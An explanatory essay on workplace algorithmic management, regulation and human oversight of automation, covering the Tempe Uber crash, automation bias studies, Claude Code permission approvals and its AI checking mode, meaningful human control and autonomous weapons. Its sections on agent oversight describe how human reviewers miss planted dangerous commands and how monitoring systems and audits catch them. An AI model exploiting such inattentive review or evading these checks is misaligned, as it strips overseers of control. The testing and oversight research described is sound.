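The Platform Work Directive does apply to simpler software, but it covers only people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers, and not employees in ordinary call centres or warehouses. It gives platform workers the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Platforms may not process data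 about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and only a human may decide to close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

Leanne can still rely on data protection law, including Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions. But Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. Her employer could tell her exactly what it records and why without giving her any more control over her pace.

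The Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. The proposal was still unpublished on 9 December 2026, when *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was due on 15 December. Leaked drafts would ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities or monitor their cognitive state. One draft would let national governments allow exceptions, such as tracking stress, focus and fatigue in high-risk work. It would also make member states responsible for keeping algorithmic management proportionate, in consultation with unions and employers' groups.

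Few employers are likely to be reading brain signals today, so the rule on proportionality could affect far more people. It is also vaguer, so its effect would depend largely on how each country interpreted it. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to go further. They propose the same rights in every sector, whatever the technology, including risk assessments before an employer introduces a system, independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. They would also keep employers responsible for software they buy. The text could still change before the Commission adopts it, and the European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it.

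Britain has no law specifically on AI, so regulators in each sector apply general principles. The OECD describes the American rules as a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local law. In September 2026, California enacted three laws on automated decisions and surveillance at work (SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331). The year before, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

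### What workers gain from having a say

An individual worker can rarely refuse monitoring, because her employer can replace her with someone who doesn't object. Her consent is therefore weak evidence that she accepts it. A union or works council has more power to change the terms, and can negotiate over what the software records, whether scores affect pay and who reviews them.

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* reports on an OECD experiment at three German manufacturing firms that tested what consultation can achieve. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system that the researchers could alter to change productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to design the system, and agreed on a version that they thought would keep the productivity gains while making the jobs better.

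This is encouraging because it suggests software can be productive without taking so much control away from workers. But the participants judged a simulation, and nobody checked whether the gains lasted through a year of real production. The researchers call for tests with more people and in other sectors and countries. German works councils also have legal rights that strengthen their bargaining position, and an employer who can ignore workers' views has less reason to compromise.

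Other evidence also suggests that workers' influence matters. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, cites Nordic findings that the harms are milder where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. The Norwegian survey found that the consequences depended on workplace conditions. Denmark has strong unions but had the highest share of affected workers in the European survey, so unions don't necessarily keep algorithmic management out. They may have more influence over how employers use the software than over whether they use it.

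Consultation often gives workers much less influence than this. In the OECD survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about these tools, but TUAC notes that they mainly consulted managers. In a Finnish survey that FEPS describes, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt able to influence decisions about the use of algorithms. Many of the British call centres consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, when it was too late to influence how it would affect pay or discipline. Aloisi and De Stefano argue for collective bargaining over the introduction and design of these systems, because workers who only hear about a system shortly before it arrives have no real influence.

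Bargaining has drawbacks too. It takes time, and a union may delay software that would have made work safer. It also gives workers a collective say, which is not the same as individual autonomy. A worker who does well on every measure might prefer a bonus based on her scores and find that her colleagues have negotiated it away. If she had a vote, she still had more say than if the employer had decided alone.

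Bargaining can also make an employer's promises more believable. Schlund and Zitek found that people minded algorithmic monitoring less when its purpose was to help them develop, but they warn of a backlash if an employer promises this and then uses the data to evaluate staff. Leanne can't check what happens to her scores. If her union had an agreement that managers would use them only for training, and the right to inspect their use, she would have more reason to try her joke on the next angry customer.

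## Why do people fail to supervise automated systems?

Several of the safeguards described so far depend on a person checking what software has done. A manager can correct Leanne's call score, for example, and a loan applicant can ask for human intervention under the GDPR. These safeguards work only if the person checking notices mistakes and can act on them, and people often fail to do either.

One reason is what engineers and psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have been watching a system instead of running it may not notice that anything is happening, and they are slow and clumsy when they have to take over. Another reason is automation bias, mentioned earlier in connection with AI assistants, which leads people to look at the system's answer and believe it.

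### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the out-of-the-loop problem in factories, power stations and aircraft. She observed that designers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks they didn't know how to automate. The operators usually have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

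An operator who used to control the temperature in a chemical plant by hand and now watches software do it gets less practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, but someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct himself. He then can't easily tell whether the temperature is swinging because of a fault or because of what he just did.

The operator also knows less about what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over because of an alarm has no time for this and must act on very little information.

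Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken, and people stop checking equipment that has worked for months. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because they can copy down numbers without taking them in. The software may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

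When an automated system fails, its operators suddenly need the skill and knowledge they have been losing. The situation is probably unusual, so they need above-average skill at a time when theirs is likely to be below average.

Bainbridge also identified a problem that practice cannot solve. When a company installs software because it makes decisions faster than an operator and takes more into account, the operator can't check in real time that each decision is correct. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

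She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience of dealing with failures. Despite these problems, automation doesn't necessarily make things worse overall. Flying has become much safer as aircraft have become more automated, even though pilots have the same difficulty taking over.

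### An experiment on taking over

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions. They varied how much the program did. Some participants decided alone, some received advice, some had a program that acted once they agreed, and some had one that acted unless they vetoed its choice. At the highest level of automation, the program made every decision itself. The program then failed, and participants had to carry on without it.

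People who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. They had seen the basic information about as well as the others, but they understood less of what it meant for the task. Those who had kept some part in the decisions lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working out what to do to passively receiving the results.

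The experiment was too short for anyone to lose a skill through years of disuse, so it shows that people can lose track of a situation much sooner. But the task was artificial and nobody was in danger, so the size of the delay is weak evidence of how a pilot or a nurse would perform.

### How many errors does a supervisor catch?

Suppose an AI agent handles refunds and account changes for an online shop. It takes 1,000 actions a day and gets ten of them wrong. Its supervisor, Tom, has time to check 100 actions, which he picks at random. On average, those 100 include one error. He spots 80% of the errors in the actions he checks, so on average he catches 0.8 errors a day and misses 9.2.

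More careful reading would hardly help Tom, since even a perfect reviewer would catch only one error a day this way. If he examined all 1,000 actions and still spotted 80% of the errors, he would catch eight. But at 30 seconds each, this would take over eight hours, and only one action in 100 would contain an error. If boredom cut the share of errors he spots to 8%, he would again catch only 0.8 a day.

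Now suppose the shop sends Tom the 100 actions that are hardest to reverse or involve the most money, such as deleted accounts and large refunds, and that these include six of the ten errors. He catches 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 errors with the same amount of work. He also comes across an error about once in 17 actions, which should make it easier to stay alert. If risky actions go wrong no more often than others, he still catches only 0.8 errors, but these are the errors that would have done the most damage.

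This depends on the shop identifying risky actions correctly. If its software labels three of those six errors as routine, Tom never sees them and catches only 2.4 of the six on average. The shop would therefore still need to randomly check a few of the actions labeled routine.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of targeting for AI agents because people cannot approve every step in a long sequence of actions. It proposes matching review to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The timing of review also matters. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, write that agents act quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a company's work. If Tom reviews the day's actions at five o'clock, he may find a wrongly deleted account only after the agent has cancelled all the customer's orders.

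### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, streaming a television programme on her phone. Her job was to watch the road and the software, with her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

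According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it changed the classification, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

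The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. The engineers had set it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to guard against false alarms and let the operator take control. After that second, a crash was unavoidable, and the engineers had designed the software not to use emergency braking only to reduce its severity. Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer away 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

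The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

But the investigators also described long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and criticised Uber for doing too little about it. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible interference with its own radar. Later tests suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

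Misplaced trust is a more likely explanation for this crash than the half-hour limit on attention. The crash happened 19 minutes into the trip, and Vasquez had been streaming video from the start. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the investigators noted that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. She may also have streamed video simply because nobody enforced the rule against it.

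When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car. It installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds, and it later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. These measures made it easier to supervise the car well, whereas a stricter rule against phones would still have relied on one person's attention.

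### Who takes the blame?

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. According to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the Tempe crash as an example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system she had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. The people who designed or managed the system may then escape attention.

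One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had stuck open, and the control room had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in a different tank, so they wrongly believed there was too much water.

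Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost track of what the plane was doing. Two of the three pilots had significant flying experience only in highly automated Airbuses. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes on this model, but had not yet replaced them on this plane. American news coverage still focused on the pilots. Elish adds that United States aviation rules have long made the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying is automated.

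Moral crumple zones do not appear after every accident. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the software before the accidents became widely known.

Vasquez fits the concept less well than the Air France pilots do, because they were trying to understand an emergency, whereas she could have avoided hers by looking at the road. It is fair to blame her for watching television, but Uber also deserves blame for choosing to give one person a monotonous job and rarely check on her. If only the driver faces consequences, other companies have less reason to design the job differently.

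### Automation bias among professionals

People who use a chatbot usually read its answers, so boredom is less of a problem for them than for someone watching a road. The greater danger is that they accept a wrong answer. This automation bias is different from the loss of skill examined in the colonoscopy studies described earlier, because it can mislead doctors who have kept their skills.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose patients in six written cases. The doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

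All the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its answers. Training therefore doesn't reliably prevent automation bias, though the study can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The sample was small, and the assistant was wrong in half of all cases, far more often than most doctors would tolerate for long.

Better systems may make people check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from AI. Recruiters with a higher-quality system put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a lower-quality one. The experiment predates the widespread use of chatbots at work, but its results match the NTSB's research findings on older kinds of automation.

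A much larger test in 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. The test, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

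If Tom were as inattentive as the average tester, he could read all 1,000 of his agent's actions and catch fewer than two of the ten errors. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, although not what for.

### What users of AI agents approve

Anthropic found that ordinary Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them. Most commands are probably safe to approve, so the 97% rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Plans are also easier to evaluate than single commands, because users can compare them with what they wanted, and they come up less often.

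Many users stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though half of all turns still lasted less than about 45 seconds.

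Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions behind them. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

This is plausible, and it would mean that people can still supervise Claude while using automatic approval. But an interruption doesn't show that the user caught a dangerous mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. There may also be more to interrupt when nobody has approved the steps beforehand. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other beginners from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changes how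 people supervise.

Agents can also draw a person back into supervising by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only if the agent recognises that it is unsure, and an agent that confidently misunderstands an instruction won't ask.

In Anthropic's sample of actions by other companies' agents, about 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), which are the easiest to supervise. A Claude model classified the actions from data that did not show whether anyone reviewed the work later. The people involved may also have been as inattentive as most of the 1,053 testers.

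Some products give users few chances to intervene even if they are paying attention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that users could not easily steer or stop five of them during a task. Six agents for businesses could start work in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and complete it with no human involvement. Five of the 30 offered a "watch mode" that let users follow critical actions live.

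Anthropic responded to its results by having software do much of the checking. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. This system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in showing that people can safely leave it running, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

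Auto mode may leave users with a version of Bainbridge's problem. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A user who has paid no attention for an hour then has to judge the actions that the checking software found suspicious. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

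Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use, according to the European Commission's summary. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, managing workers and scoring borrowers.

The person who oversees the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

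Article 26(2) separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank could not meet this requirement by giving the task to a junior employee who isn't allowed to overrule the software.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit-scoring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards. Providers that follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

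The standards could matter a great deal, because Article 14 is vague about how well oversight has to work. It doesn't specify how many cases a person may review in an hour or how many errors they have to catch. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias looks especially weak after the Pakistani trial, in which doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice. Even if a provider includes a warning in the manual and a stop button on the screen, the user might still approve everything.

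### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks laws that require human oversight of algorithms can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found that they assign tasks people mostly can't perform, according to the available evidence. Reviewers often miss an algorithm's mistakes, and when they overrule it, they may do so wrongly or in a biased way.

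Green's more troubling claim is that promising human oversight helps governments justify using flawed systems. An agency that wants to use an unreliable risk score can tell its critics that an official makes the final decision. The official then takes the blame when things go wrong, much as in Elish's cases, and the agency and the software company face less pressure to fix the score.

For example, the court in *State v. Loomis*, discussed earlier, relied on judges to treat COMPAS scores with caution, but judges had little basis for deciding when to disregard a score.

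Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's plan and reject it. This would shift the burden of proof from individual reviewers to the institution that employs them.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails mainly when reviewers lack time, information or authority. The best evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

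The hotline staff had information of their own, including what the caller had said and the family's records. Claude Code's users usually have only the text of a command and a few seconds to review it before the next request. This contrast is consistent with the defenders' reply, but the two groups differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. The hotline result also doesn't mean that staff caught every error.

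Green could accept all this, because good conditions are expensive. Companies often buy software to save staff time, and giving a reviewer 20 minutes per case may cancel the saving. Managers will be tempted to keep the reviewer but allow less time per case, which wouldn't change the official description of the process.

Companies can test reviewers' work instead of relying on a description of it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that companies measure how long people take to approve an agent's proposals and how often they edit or reject them. Companies would also plant harmless but materially wrong proposals among the real ones, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers notice. Where a person is supposed to take over in an emergency, the company would time how long that person needs to gain competent control. If approval is a formality,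 the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. Uber could have discovered a similar problem before the Tempe crash by watching its own recordings.

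## When is it acceptable for a machine to act with no human in the loop?

Putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that a machine's actions are acceptable, because people often supervise machines badly. Sometimes a machine should act alone. An implantable defibrillator, for example, monitors a patient's heart rhythm and, if it detects one that could kill her, gives her an electric shock without human approval. Without the shock, her chance of survival would fall by roughly 7 to 10% every minute, so she might well die before a doctor could look at the reading.

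### Whose control?

A patient's control over her own life is easy to confuse with a responsible person's control over the device. The defibrillator preserves both. The patient agreed to the implant and can ask a doctor to switch it off. Her cardiologist chose the heart rate at which it acts, knows that it sometimes mistakes a harmless fast rhythm for a deadly one, and can answer for the settings.

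Whether a machine is under human control is a separate question from whether it reduces someone's autonomy. A pilot who fires a guided missile may have full control of it, but the people in the building it hits have no control over what happens. Conversely, a runner might let a free app by an anonymous developer pick her route every morning. Nobody she could find understands the app or would answer for its mistakes, but she can ignore it whenever she likes, so it hardly reduces her autonomy.

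Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on "loss of control" is about people failing to constrain an AI system, whereas people ultimately care about things like food and friendship. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example if faulty ordering software leaves a town's shops empty. One person can also have control of a situation while another has lost it, which adds to Prunkl's complaint that official guidelines don't specify which humans they mean.

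### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is an influential account that sets out two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. On that theory, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour but be unable to. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but they are someone else's.

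The first condition is tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that matter to them, in a wide enough range of circumstances. Suppose software learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and gets them all right, but it is detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Even while its answers are correct, it is not tracking what its users care about, and it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

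The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for its effects. She doesn't have to be present when it acts. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would be driving.

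If nobody meets the second condition, there may be a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) describes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

### An approval button can fail both conditions

Suppose software in an intensive care unit uses a patient's weight and blood pressure to propose a new dose of sedative every few minutes for a nurse to approve. One patient has asked for as little sedation as possible this afternoon because her daughter is visiting, but the software cannot record this. The nurse, who is looking after several people, sees the proposed dose and a button to approve it, and she almost always presses the button.

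The dose would be the same whatever the patient wanted, so the system fails to track a reason that matters. It may also fail on tracing, because no one person both understands the software's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The engineers know that the software ignores patients' wishes, but they assume that nurses will correct for this. The hospital's managers accept responsibility for the doses, but they believe the software accounts for everything important. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem with weapons, where programmers may understand a system's limits without feeling responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the system.

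Suppose the hospital replaces the system with a pump that adjusts the dose by itself. A doctor enters limits for each patient, including how alert the patient wants to be. The pump sounds an alarm if the patient's readings leave the range in which the manufacturer tested it. The doctor has trained on the pump, knows when it is likely to go wrong and accepts that she is accountable for it. Although nobody approves individual doses, this pump is much more plausibly under meaningful human control than the old system.

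The account doesn't settle which reasons are relevant, whose they are or how reliably a system must respond to them. A company could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming an employee as responsible, which might only create another of Elish's moral crumple zones. And control doesn't make an action right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage may have meaningful control of it, which is why she is guilty.

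### Driverless taxis

A late passenger can't tell a driverless taxi to break the speed limit. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, this doesn't reduce meaningful control, because the car should follow the traffic rules society has set through public authorities, and sometimes unwritten conventions among road users, but not one person's own reading of them. They add that engineers can make tracking easier by changing the road. For example, a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

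The best published crash figures come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

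Waymo employees did the analysis. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The distance, 56.7 million miles, was also too short to draw strong conclusions about deaths, because at the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.7. Still, the differences in injuries are large, and it would be hard to use these figures to justify putting a bored safety driver in every car.

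A good average can hide particular failures of tracking. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had been passing stopped school buses. The law forbids this because children may be crossing. A worse failure happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Waymo's rival Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but any driver who knew that a woman was under the car would have had an overwhelming reason not to move.

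California then suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. A regulator can hold someone answerable for a crash only if the company is honest about what happened, so tracing responsibility depends on institutions as well as on engineers' understanding.

Bringing in a human can also make things worse. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But some sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the company said the backlog of requests added to the congestion.

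### Clinical decisions

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. No eye specialist reads the images. The clinic receives an instruction either to refer the patient to a specialist or to test again in 12 months. In the trial behind the decision, the software correctly identified about 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and about 90% of those who didn't.

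Some patients with the disease will therefore wait a year for another test, and the delay could harm their sight. But many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, and a test at their ordinary clinic may be the only one they get. The task is narrow, and a specialist examines everyone the software refers. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the software, has argued that makers of such tools should accept liability for the tools' errors, which would help with tracing.

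Most clinical AI advises doctors instead of replacing them. Liu and Xu argue that a doctor who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to change it, and that her version must take effect. An employer could undermine this without changing the software, for instance by disciplining doctors who disagree with the tool too often.

According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), which draws on an announcement by the governor's office, new California laws ensure that doctors and other licensed providers can use their own professional judgement when AI tools are involved in a patient's care. Developers must also take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias.

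Such a law protects a doctor who disagrees with the software, but it can't make her think independently. The Pakistani doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output were free to reject them. The law protects the doctor's control, which is different from the patient's, because a doctor may overrule the software and still ignore what the patient wants.

### Weapons that choose their targets

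UN guidance defines autonomous weapons systems as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains. The people affected by these weapons have no control over them, so the argument is mostly about whether anyone responsible does.

One objection to autonomous weapons is that they may be unable to follow the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, use proportionate force and attack only when military necessity justifies it. A machine might recognise a rifle but not that the man carrying it is guarding his goats. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has replied that machines could eventually obey these laws better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is clearly identified, and it won't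 kill out of fear or revenge. This is a serious argument, given what frightened soldiers have done. But a remotely piloted drone also keeps its operator out of danger, so an army can get part of the benefit without letting a machine choose whom to attack.

Critics also fear a responsibility gap. Some, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks control can come earlier, if commanders follow proper targeting procedures and use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that current procedures are enough. A rule can make a commander responsible without giving her the knowledge she needs to judge, among other things, whether civilians are nearby, whether the enemy could tamper with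 the software and whether her staff could switch the weapon off in time.

The argument from dignity is that a machine should never decide whether a human being dies, however accurate it is. Defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victims either. The critics' best answer is that a person at least decided to fire at that place, and the main disagreement is over how much that decision matters. Nobody has shown that a machine can kill half as many civilians as weapons under human control do. But if one did, many of the civilians at risk would presumably prefer it, and an appeal to their dignity would then have to override their wishes.

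Speed is the strongest argument for autonomy, but it applies only to some weapons. Israel's Trophy system protects tanks by intercepting rockets fired from close by, and no human could approve each interception in time. Software that searches a town for people to kill seldom has to act that quickly, unless the enemy's weapons are also automated. In that case, each side's automation leaves the other less time to think.

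### American policy and the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, allows autonomous weapons and doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems that intercept fast attacks are exempt from this review.

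In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

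Anthropic objected to the weapons on the grounds that current models are not reliable enough for them, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports. Better models could in principle overcome this objection, which concerns tracking, but not the argument from dignity.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government, finding that it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge replied that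 the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about letting a private supplier decide what an elected government's armed forces may do. But the people who best understand a model's limits often work for its developer. If commanders can disregard the developer's warnings, the people who understand the system may again not be the people responsible for it.

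### The 2026 UN talks

The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

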